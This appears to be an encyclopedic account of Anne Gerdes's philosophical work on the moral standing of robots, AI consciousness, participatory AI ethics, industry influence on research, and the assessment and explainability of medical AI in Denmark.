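Kant thought that animals cannot place anyone under an obligation, but that cruelty to them dulls the sympathy people need in order to treat one another well. The duty not to torture a dog is therefore an indirect duty, which concerns the dog but which a person owes to himself. Kant said much the same about the wanton destruction of beautiful things in nature, such as crystals, and a robot that cannot suffer may be more like a crystal than a dog. He even approved of gratitude to an old horse or dog,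 as if it were a member of the household. But he warned against mistaking a duty *regarding* a being for a duty *to* it, which is close to the mistake Gerdes sees in the relational turn.

Coeckelbergh had criticised indirect arguments five years before her article. They place the whole reason for treating a being well in the person who acts, when part of it should surely lie in the being itself. They may also protect very little, since someone could maintain his compassion by being kind to a single pet robot. The criticism is strong for animals, because burning a cat is wrong mainly because of what it does to the cat, but it is weaker for robots unless burning a robot harms the robot itself.

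### A smashed robot

Suppose the residents of a nursing home have a companion robot. They have named it and take turns holding it on their laps. A visitor who finds it creepy smashes it with a hammer.

On the relational view, this robot had a place in the residents' lives that an identical one in a warehouse lacks, so a replacement from the insurer may not make things right. In *Why Care About Robots?*, Coeckelbergh (2018) emphasises the role of language and appearance in people's concern for robots, and recommends "less certainty and more caution and patience" about moral standing.

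As with the robot kicked over for fun, a Kantian can explain most of this by the visitor's duties to the home and to the residents, whose attachment he ignored. The visitor also failed in a duty to himself by giving in to a destructive impulse. This explanation leaves out the residents' sense that he did something terrible to the robot, and Gerdes could attribute that sense to the "as if".

The two views give different answers if, in a fire, a carer has time to bring out either a robot that everyone loves or a resident with advanced dementia whom nobody visits. Robert Sparrow, whom Gerdes cites, proposed a test of this kind in 2004, in which a machine has the moral standing of a person only if choosing between it and a human is a real dilemma. The carer's choice is plainly not a dilemma. But if moral status depends only on relations, the robot seems to have the stronger claim to be rescued.

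Coeckelbergh would not save the robot either. In 2010 he wrote that people feel they owe robots less than humans, who can literally claim their rights. But this ability is the sort of property he wanted to do without, and this resident has lost it.

Kant has a similar difficulty, since he bases human dignity on reason. Gerdes could answer with another book she cites, Alasdair MacIntyre's *Dependent Rational Animals*, which treats dependence on others as a normal part of human life. A human-centred ethics can then include the resident as one of the people who look after one another. Singer would object that this favours humans merely for being human, which is hard to dismiss in the case of animals. But the objection does little to support moral consideration for the robot, which has no interests to weigh by Singer's own test.

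### Does cruelty to robots spread?

On the Kantian view, the visitor who smashed the residents' robot wronged the residents, whether or not cruelty to robots makes people crueller. If a man instead buys a companion robot, smashes it at home and tells nobody, his duty to himself is the only remaining ground for objecting, because no one else owns the robot or is fond of it.

In his lectures, Kant argued that we have an indirect duty to animals because being cruel to them also hardens us towards people. Extending this argument to robots takes another step, because robots, unlike dogs, do not suffer as far as anyone knows. Researchers have argued for decades about whether fighting simulated people in video games makes players more aggressive. Someone who thinks of a robot as an appliance may lose no sympathy by smashing it. There is more reason to worry about someone who half believes the robot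 is in pain and enjoys that.

A Kantian can argue, without evidence about later behaviour, that taking pleasure in something that looks like suffering is already a fault of character. But the Kantian then has to explain why an actor or a game player is not at fault, and the argument gives other people little reason to interfere with what someone does at home.

About ten years after his first paper, Coeckelbergh developed an indirect argument of his own in the journal *Minds and Machines*, starting from Kant's example of a man who has his dog shot. He assumed for the sake of argument that robots have no moral standing in themselves. People should still give a robot indirect standing, he argued, if any one of these conditions holds:

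- Other people would see someone who mistreated the robot as a bad person or a danger to humans.
- A user has become attached to it.
- It takes part in shared play or work that ought to continue.
- Its users seriously doubt whether it has moral standing.

He recognised that claims about the effects of mistreating robots need evidence that is difficult to get, so he preferred to speak of virtue. Attachment alone is enough reason to protect the residents' robot, and a Kantian would agree that it should be protected. He credited the researcher Kate Darling, not Gerdes, with the idea of applying Kant's argument to robots, but it brought him much closer to Gerdes's position. They could still disagree about doubt over whether the robot has a mind, since someone who is sure it has none has no reason to be cautious on its behalf.

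Gunkel has avoided indirect arguments, objecting that they make the protection of robots entirely about humans. Gerdes could agree that they do but deny that this is a flaw.

### The 2022 collection

The collection that Gerdes edited with both men contains 15 articles on whether robots should have "standing". The editors take the word from the American legal scholar Christopher Stone, who asked in the 1970s whether trees should have legal standing. Their editorial begins with a 2016 proposal in the European Parliament that robots might need to count as "electronic persons". They write that social robots appear to be more than tools, because people respond to them as social beings. They call relational ethics promising, but they also present a counterpoint by Henrik Skaug Sætra, who doubts that the relational approach avoids the problems it was meant to solve.

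The editors say they want to map the possible answers rather than promote one, so the editorial is not evidence that Gerdes had changed her mind. Some of the articles support her side. Maartje de Graaf and colleagues asked non-experts about specific rights for robots, adapted from human rights documents, and found that the answers depended largely on what people thought robots could think and feel, now or in the future. Ordinary people therefore seem to judge robots by their properties, which is the approach Coeckelbergh wants to replace. He could answer that these beliefs depend on how robots appear to people.

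Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter found that only about a third of the American adults they surveyed were likely to favour granting AI personhood and legal standing, even if it were sentient. Kamil Mamak examined how concern for robots could conflict with laws that put human welfare first and sometimes require people to protect other humans, as in the nursing home fire.

### The case against AI consciousness

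The dispute over "as if" would change if someone could show that there is never a mind behind a machine's behaviour. Walther and Gerdes try to show this in their 2026 paper on AI consciousness, whose abstract appears in ETHICOMP's *Program for Wednesday, September 17th* (2025). The paper is about phenomenal consciousness, the fact that there is something it is like to taste chocolate or scrape a knee.

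Walther and Gerdes reject computational functionalism, the view that the right organisation of information processing is enough for consciousness. Its supporters use theories such as Global Workspace Theory, in which a thought becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. If such broadcasting is enough for consciousness, engineers could build a conscious machine.

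They argue instead from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience from the first-person point of view. Their main premise is that consciousness is a "transcendental precondition" for experience, meaning that nothing could appear to anyone without it. It is therefore not itself one of the things that appear. They add that consciousness is irreducibly lived, embodied and first-personal, and conclude that it cannot emerge in silicon-based systems.

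The claim that consciousness is first-personal cannot support this conclusion on its own. A description of a chip leaves out what experience is like, but so does a description of a brain, and brains are conscious. The argument therefore depends on embodiment. Since a robot has a body of a kind, Walther and Gerdes need to say what a living body has that a robot's lacks. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the related view that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms.

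*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) classifies 14 objections to consciousness in digital computers by strength and subject. The weakest objections challenge computational functionalism but leave digital consciousness possible, stronger ones make it improbable in practice, and the strongest rule it out. Walther and Gerdes's conclusion is of the strongest kind, and it covers all silicon systems, not only digital ones. Their argument would therefore have to do more than refute functionalism, because a digital machine might still be conscious thanks to some feature of its hardware.

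Campero and colleagues also note that objections from the body and its surroundings can concern a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithm or its physical makeup. Each reading leaves a different kind of machine as a possible exception:

| What the objection concerns | What consciousness would need | Possible exception |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | An interaction of brain, body and surroundings that no digital computer can compute | An analog machine that interacts with its surroundings |
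| Algorithm | Analog processing, which a digital computer can imitate but not carry out | An analog chip, even one made of silicon |
| Physical makeup | The complexity of living tissue, or being part of a living system | An artificial organism |

Walther and Gerdes probably need an objection about physical makeup, because only that kind would exclude everything made of silicon. It is also the hardest kind to establish by reflecting on human experience. Such reflection may show that human consciousness is entirely bodily, but a phenomenologist can examine only human consciousness from the inside. Schwitzgebel (2026) argues against introspective and conceptual arguments of this general type in a chapter of *AI and Consciousness*. He also describes the view that AI could be conscious in the near term as mainstream among experts.

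The 2026 paper supports Gerdes's 2015 position by supplying a premise it lacked. If no silicon machine can be conscious, treating the "as if" as true of one will always be a mistake. But her warning doesn't need so strong a premise. *When Consciousness Becomes an Unstable Inference Anchor* (2026) identifies the central ethical problem as the error of taking a machine's performance as evidence of experience or moral status. That can be an error even if some future machine is conscious. One reason comes from Integrated Information Theory, which ties consciousness to a system's causal structure. As Campero and colleagues explain, the theory implies that an unconscious system could reproduce any behaviour of a conscious one.

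The two papers fit together less well on what moral status depends on. Wasserziehr (2025), in *The moral ambiguity of the AI consciousness debate*, starts from the intuition that being conscious is enough to give a being moral status of its own, though he finds the word "conscious" ambiguous when applied to nonliving things. Kant did not share this intuition. He never doubted that dogs feel pain, but he denied that people have direct duties to them. Anyone who agrees with him could also deny direct duties to a robot that feels pain but cannot reason, so the 2015 argument does not depend on the 2026 one. Readers who think Kant was wrong about dogs will need the 2026 argument, because for them the case against owing robots anything is only as strong as the case against robots being conscious.

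## Who should shape AI ethics, and AI in health care

People can wrong one another through machines, even if nobody can wrong a machine itself. For example, a council that relies on faulty software may refuse help to a resident who needs it, and the resident may never learn why. Since about 2020, much of Gerdes's work has dealt with such cases and with who should have a say in them.

### Designing with the people affected

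In *A participatory data-centric approach to AI Ethics by Design*, published online in December 2021, Gerdes starts from the unjustified, biased and discriminatory results that often accompany machine learning. "Data-centric" is a term from machine learning. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, whom she cites, had urged developers to spend less effort on models and more on data. "Participatory" refers to participatory design, a Scandinavian tradition in which the people who will use or be subject to a system help design it.

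An American case shows why the data matter. *AI-etik i sundhedsvæsenet* ("AI ethics in the health service"; Gerdes, Fasterholdt and Rasmussen, 2024) describes a tool for finding the sickest patients that predicted what each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system had long treated dark-skinned patients differently, so the tool gave them risk scores that were too low. The model may have predicted costs well, but it was a mistake to use cost as a measure of illness.

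Gerdes draws on participatory design, on value sensitive design, and on newer ways of documenting data and models. If a municipality applied these methods to software that predicts which elderly residents will fall, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The developers work out whom the software will affect and what those people value. A resident may care more about staying in her own flat than about avoiding every fall.
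2. They put these questions to residents and care workers. In the Scandinavian tradition, they also let people try rough mock-ups or act out a working day with the new system.
3. They write a datasheet, which records where the data came from and what is missing. Care workers can help here, since they may know that some residents hide their falls for fear of ending up in a nursing home.
4. They check whether the software's features support the values from the first step, and publish a model card that gives its accuracy for different groups.

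Gerdes also cites her 2008 study of Danish home care, in which care workers had to fit their work to fixed standards. A procedure like this would let them object to a standard before it is built into the software. But the municipality has usually decided to adopt the software before anyone invites them to take part.

### The argument against industry influence

In a 2022 article, Gerdes cast doubt on this kind of work, arguing that the tech industry had taken over the agenda of AI ethics, partly through its money and partly because ethicists had adopted its way of posing problems.

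Her argument about funding relies on Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, who compared big tech companies' support for academic research with the tobacco industry's. They pointed out that leading AI conferences depend on company funding. The worry is that researchers who need grants and data will drift towards questions that companies are happy to see answered, though neither they nor Gerdes accuse individual researchers of dishonesty. A company that sells face recognition might gladly fund work on making it equally accurate for everyone, but it has less reason to fund work on whether the police should use it at all.

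Gerdes thinks other funders then follow the companies' lead, because they pay researchers to address the problems that the companies have caused. Her example is a 100 million kroner funding call that the Danish foundations Villum and Velux announced in 2019. All this shows that companies have the means to steer research, but not how far they do. To find out, someone would have to compare the questions chosen by researchers with and without industry money.

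Her second claim is that people who use value-driven design, which includes value sensitive design, tend to treat an ethical problem as something a better product can solve, because they are looking for ways to build one. IBM's face recognition, for instance, worked well for white men but badly for women with darker skin, and IBM responded with a more varied set of faces. The researcher Kate Crawford objected that the new data still sorted people into two genders and into races. IBM could have added more categories, but it could not have determined by improving the data whether it should classify people by their faces at all.

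In one of her two Danish examples, the finance minister set up a board to advise the government on digitalising the public sector and chose the general manager of Microsoft Denmark and Iceland to chair it. This was a clear conflict of interest because Microsoft sells software to public authorities, although the appointment alone doesn't show that the board's advice favoured the company.

The other example is Sundhedsplatformen, an IT platform that 17 Danish hospitals used. From 2019 to 2021 it ran a faulty version of a model that estimates the risks of heart surgery. The model underestimated the risk of complications after bypass operations, and up to 500 patients may have had surgery although they belonged to a higher-risk group. Gerdes is right that hospitals need people to watch over such systems. But the case gives little support to her argument about industry influence, and it counts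 somewhat against her impatience with technical fixes, since those patients needed one.

As a remedy, Gerdes looks to the early Scandinavian projects that later became participatory design. Those researchers, often Marxists, worked with trade unions to study how computers affected workers' control over their jobs. They also tried to change laws and agreements, and openly took the weaker side. Gerdes wants AI ethicists to do the same for the people whom AI harms most, such as welfare recipients whom the authorities profile, and not to treat AI as inevitable. In the municipality, a researcher working this way might ask whether the council is buying the software to cut the night staff, a question that datasheets do not include.

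The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has warned that activism can damage researchers' credibility, and that they must never claim expertise they lack. Gerdes agrees about expertise but replies that researchers are not the only experts, because the people affected know their own situation. This answers half of the warning well. Residents know better than anyone what it is like to live with a fall alarm, but they don't necessarily know whether it prevents broken hips.

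The other half, about credibility, is harder to answer, because a researcher who takes the weaker side must first decide which side that is. If new software would shorten the queue for scans but eliminate hospital secretaries' jobs, the patients and the secretaries would have conflicting interests, though both are weaker than the hospital. Gerdes does warn her colleagues against a paternalistic belief that they know best.

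### Does the criticism apply to her own method?

One of the methods Gerdes discussed in 2022 was Umbrello and van de Poel's adaptation of value sensitive design to AI, described in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (2021). They adapted it partly because people may not understand how a system learns certain things, which makes transparency and accountability more important. Gerdes granted that their approach gives a deeper understanding of the ethical problems, but she objected that value sensitive design attends to the people involved in a project and neglects the political conflicts around it.

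Much the same is true of her 2021 method. Its datasheets and model cards resemble the technical tools that she said in 2022 had replaced politics in design. Residents who help improve the data for a fall predictor do not thereby gain a say in whether the money should go to staff instead. The participatory half of the method could give them that say, but only if they can stop the project. Gerdes already knew of the problem in 2021, since she cited an article by Susanne Bødker and Morten Kyng on why participatory design needs to address big issues again.

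In 2022 Gerdes criticised value sensitive design for staying inside technical practice, but her 2023 review of the method with Frandsen found that it had hardly entered that practice. Gerdes and colleagues cite the review as evidence that the method has contributed little to the actual development of systems. They add that developers often find such approaches far too general and prefer purely technical tools for handling bias and privacy.

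Both could be true, because a method can take up ethicists' time and shape their questions without changing much software. But if so, the main harm is that ethicists neglected other questions, and the method can't have given the industry much practical help. The review is also a warning for her own proposal, which asks busy developers for more meetings and documents.

Her complaint about politics was not new. In 2021, *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* had already offered starting points for taking power into account, so the method may not inherently neglect politics.

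### Doubts about general intelligence

In the 2022 article, Gerdes also expressed doubts about artificial general intelligence, AI that can act intelligently in any domain. Researchers affiliated with DeepMind had suggested that it might emerge from powerful enough systems that learn by seeking rewards. Gerdes replied that DeepMind's successes did not show this to be feasible. She cited Moravec's paradox, that much of what people find easy is hard for computers and vice versa. She also complained that exaggerated promises were distorting public debate.

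She made her comments in 2022, when she could still describe existing AI as narrow. By late 2026, general-purpose models were writing most of the leading laboratories' code and had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Success at some tasks still does not guarantee success at all of them, but anyone who calls AI narrow now has many more successes to explain.

By 2024 Gerdes's emphasis had changed. She and her colleagues described AI as a term for systems that analyse, learn, decide and create as humans do, but they still warned that successes elsewhere do not carry over directly to fields like medicine, where mistakes can be fatal and data are scarce. Their warning concerns the use of AI in hospitals and leaves open how intelligent AI may become.

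### MAS-AI

*Model for ASsessing the value of Artificial Intelligence in medical imaging (MAS-AI)* (Fasterholdt, Kjølhede and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that helps hospital managers decide whether to adopt a medical AI system. Using it can lead them to reject the system, which design methods rarely do. Its developers, who included Gerdes and a patient representative, reviewed earlier assessments, interviewed leading Danish AI researchers, and held two workshops with decision makers, patient organisations and researchers. They chose medical imaging because AI was already mature there.

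An assessment has two steps. In the first, the hospital describes the patients and their illness, how the developers built the system, and the ethical and legal issues. In the second, people from several professions assess the system's safety, clinical effects and costs, and what it means for the organisation and the patients.

To find out whether others considered these the right topics, Fasterholdt, Schrøder and colleagues (2026), in *Validity and transferability of Model for ASsessing the value of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 95 people at four workshops between November 2021 and October 2023. Gerdes took part in the investigation and helped to revise the article. The participants rated each topic from 0 (not important) to 3 (highly important). The team had decided beforehand to accept a domain if at least 70% gave it a 2 or a 3, and all nine domains passed in all three countries:

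| Domain | Denmark (27 people) | Canada (33) | Italy (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health problem and description | 100% | 97% | 89% |
| Technology | 96% | 100% | 86% |
| Ethics | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Law | 100% | 91% | 71% |
| Safety | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Clinical aspects | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Economics | 92% | 100% | 83% |
| Organisation | 88% | 97% | 73% |
| Patients | 93% | 100% | 89% |

The countries differed significantly on ethics, law, economics and organisation. Only 63% of the Italians considered equity moderately or highly important, compared with 94% of the Canadians. Fasterholdt and colleagues suspect that this is because many of the Italians were engineers, or lawyers who did not specialise in AI, but they could not match answers to professions. The Italian workshop also did not collect ratings for whole domains, so the Italian domain figures are averages of the ratings for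 the topics within them. Ethics by Design, Gerdes's own theme, received one of the lowest scores in Denmark (77%).

The team calls this a test of face validity, or whether the contents look right to the people asked. That is a modest standard, since hardly anyone will say that safety is unimportant. The team had in mind a Delphi study, which normally reports the answers back to the participants and asks them again, but this one had a single round. The ratings also cannot show that hospitals choose better systems with MAS-AI than without it. A manager who knows that all nine domains matter still has to decide what to do about a system that is accurate and cheap but works less well for some patients.

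The model also comes with advice on the process, including a recommendation to have a devil's advocate, a sceptic who can counter hype and "overpromising language". Between 84% and 88% of the participants in each country considered this recommendation important. Gerdes used the phrase "overpromising language" about the industry in 2022, so the idea may be hers.

### Explaining a machine's advice

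Many medical AI systems are black boxes: nobody can follow how they get from an image to an answer. One remedy is a post hoc explanation, in which a second, simpler model imitates the first and provides information such as which parts of an X-ray counted most. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin points out that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because an imitation that was always right would be identical to the original.

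Gerdes (2024) argues in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* that an AI system's explanations need not be complete, as long as they help a doctor and a patient decide together. This applies only after the hospital has tested the system thoroughly, first on existing data and then in the clinic that will use it.

Others think the testing is enough. They argue that doctors already rely on practices nobody can fully explain, so a hospital should judge an AI system by its results. Gerdes answers with a case from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch. An accurate but opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. If the doctor can only say that the system is usually right, the woman cannot weigh the reasons against what matters to her, so she cannot give informed consent.

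Gerdes sets lower requirements for AI when less is at stake. At Bispebjerg and Frederiksberg Hospital in Copenhagen, an algorithm checks for osteoarthritis in the knees of patients whose doctors have referred them for an MRI scan. If it finds none, the patient gets the scan at once. If it finds osteoarthritis, the patient goes to further consultations, because Danish guidelines do not approve a scan in such cases. The algorithm cannot recognise exceptions, such as a patient who also has a broken leg, so a radiologist must be able to overrule it. Patients need to know only that it follows the guidelines and that the hospital monitors it.

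The breast cancer case poses a bigger problem for Gerdes's position than she acknowledges. If the explanatory model cited the woman's family history but the original system relied on something else, she would consent for a reason that played no part in the recommendation. Testing shows how often the system is right, but not whether the explanation is true in her case. Rudin's solution is to build models that people can follow from the start. Gerdes agrees that a simpler model is preferable when it is equally accurate, which leaves post hoc explanations for cases where no such model exists.

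Gerdes also discusses a proposal by Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm to give patients a right to contest an AI diagnosis. To use this right, patients would need information about the data, possible bias, the system's accuracy and its role in the decision. Gerdes doubts that most patients could use this information. Even a patient who works with data may not be able to judge clinical data, and someone who has just received a diagnosis already has a lot to take in.

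This is in tension with her 2021 method, which relies on the people affected to help with the data. The two are compatible if the participants are a group of patients with time and expert help, rather than one frightened patient in a consultation.

### Therapy chatbots

All of this assumes that a doctor stands between the machine and the patient. In a paper in the 2026 ETHICOMP proceedings, which the University of Southern Denmark lists, Gerdes examines the ethics of using generative AI chatbots for therapy. Such chatbots are a difficult case by the standards of her 2024 article. If a user is suicidal, the stakes are as high as in cancer treatment, but there may be no professional present to question the chatbot's advice or take responsibility for it. The chatbot can give reasons when the user asks, but those reasons may not be what produced the advice. Defenders of these chatbots can reply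 that many users would otherwise have no therapist. A trial could test whether such users do better with the chatbot than on a waiting list, but it would not settle who is responsible when the advice does harm.

### The 2025 grant

In October 2025, Independent Research Fund Denmark awarded eight grants for research on AI. Gerdes received the smallest, 3.7 million kroner for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Danish Healthcare". Most of the others were about twice as large. The fund's *How do we ensure that ethics and artificial intelligence go hand in hand* describes the project's three parts.

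The first part concerns breast cancer screening in the Region of Southern Denmark. Two specialists used to examine every set of images, and the region planned to use AI routinely in screening from the end of 2025. A PhD student will interview women who have been through screening about their concerns.

Gerdes also fears that if an algorithm takes over many of the normal images, radiologists may no longer see enough of them to keep up their skills. In a randomised trial that she cites in her 2024 article, AI reduced the work of reading screening images by 44.3%. That figure does not show whether radiologists' skills decline as a result, and finding out would take years of measuring their accuracy.

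In the third part, the researchers will develop guidelines and tools for teams of clinicians and AI developers. Gerdes says that plenty of tools already exist, but that the two professions see the field differently and "the challenge is to get common ground". Given her review of value sensitive design, it is sensible to focus on this problem.

The money is public, which meets her 2022 demand for research free of industry funding. The project less clearly meets her other demand, that nobody treat AI as inevitable. Jessen (2025) writes in *New grant for research into the ethical use of AI in healthcare* that the project aims to promote responsible "development and implementation" of AI. The region had settled on AI screening before the interviews could influence that decision, so the women may affect how the region uses AI but can hardly affect whether it does. The programme behind the grant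 is meant to strengthen Denmark in the international competition over AI, according to Independent Research Fund Denmark's *53 million DKK for research in artificial intelligence*.

### In public

In December 2023, Gerdes discussed the ethical challenges of AI and her new center with Henrik Føhns on the Danish podcast Techtopia. The University of Southern Denmark lists the episode under a title that translates as "Drop the fear of AI, it's about ethics". The producers may have chosen the title, but it fits her 2022 description of AI's power as elusive and, unlike that of nuclear weapons, not directly dangerous. She was thinking of systems that profile and rank people, so the comparison is of little use for judging what more capable systems might do.

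The center's calendar includes the Danish Parliament's hearing on AI on 23 May 2024, but does not show whether she spoke there. According to her own list of talks, she lectured on AI and society in October 2025 at a meeting of Prosa, the Danish union for IT workers, and the following month joined a panel on how AI changes expertise at work. In January 2026 she gave a keynote on the ethical challenges of AI in health care.
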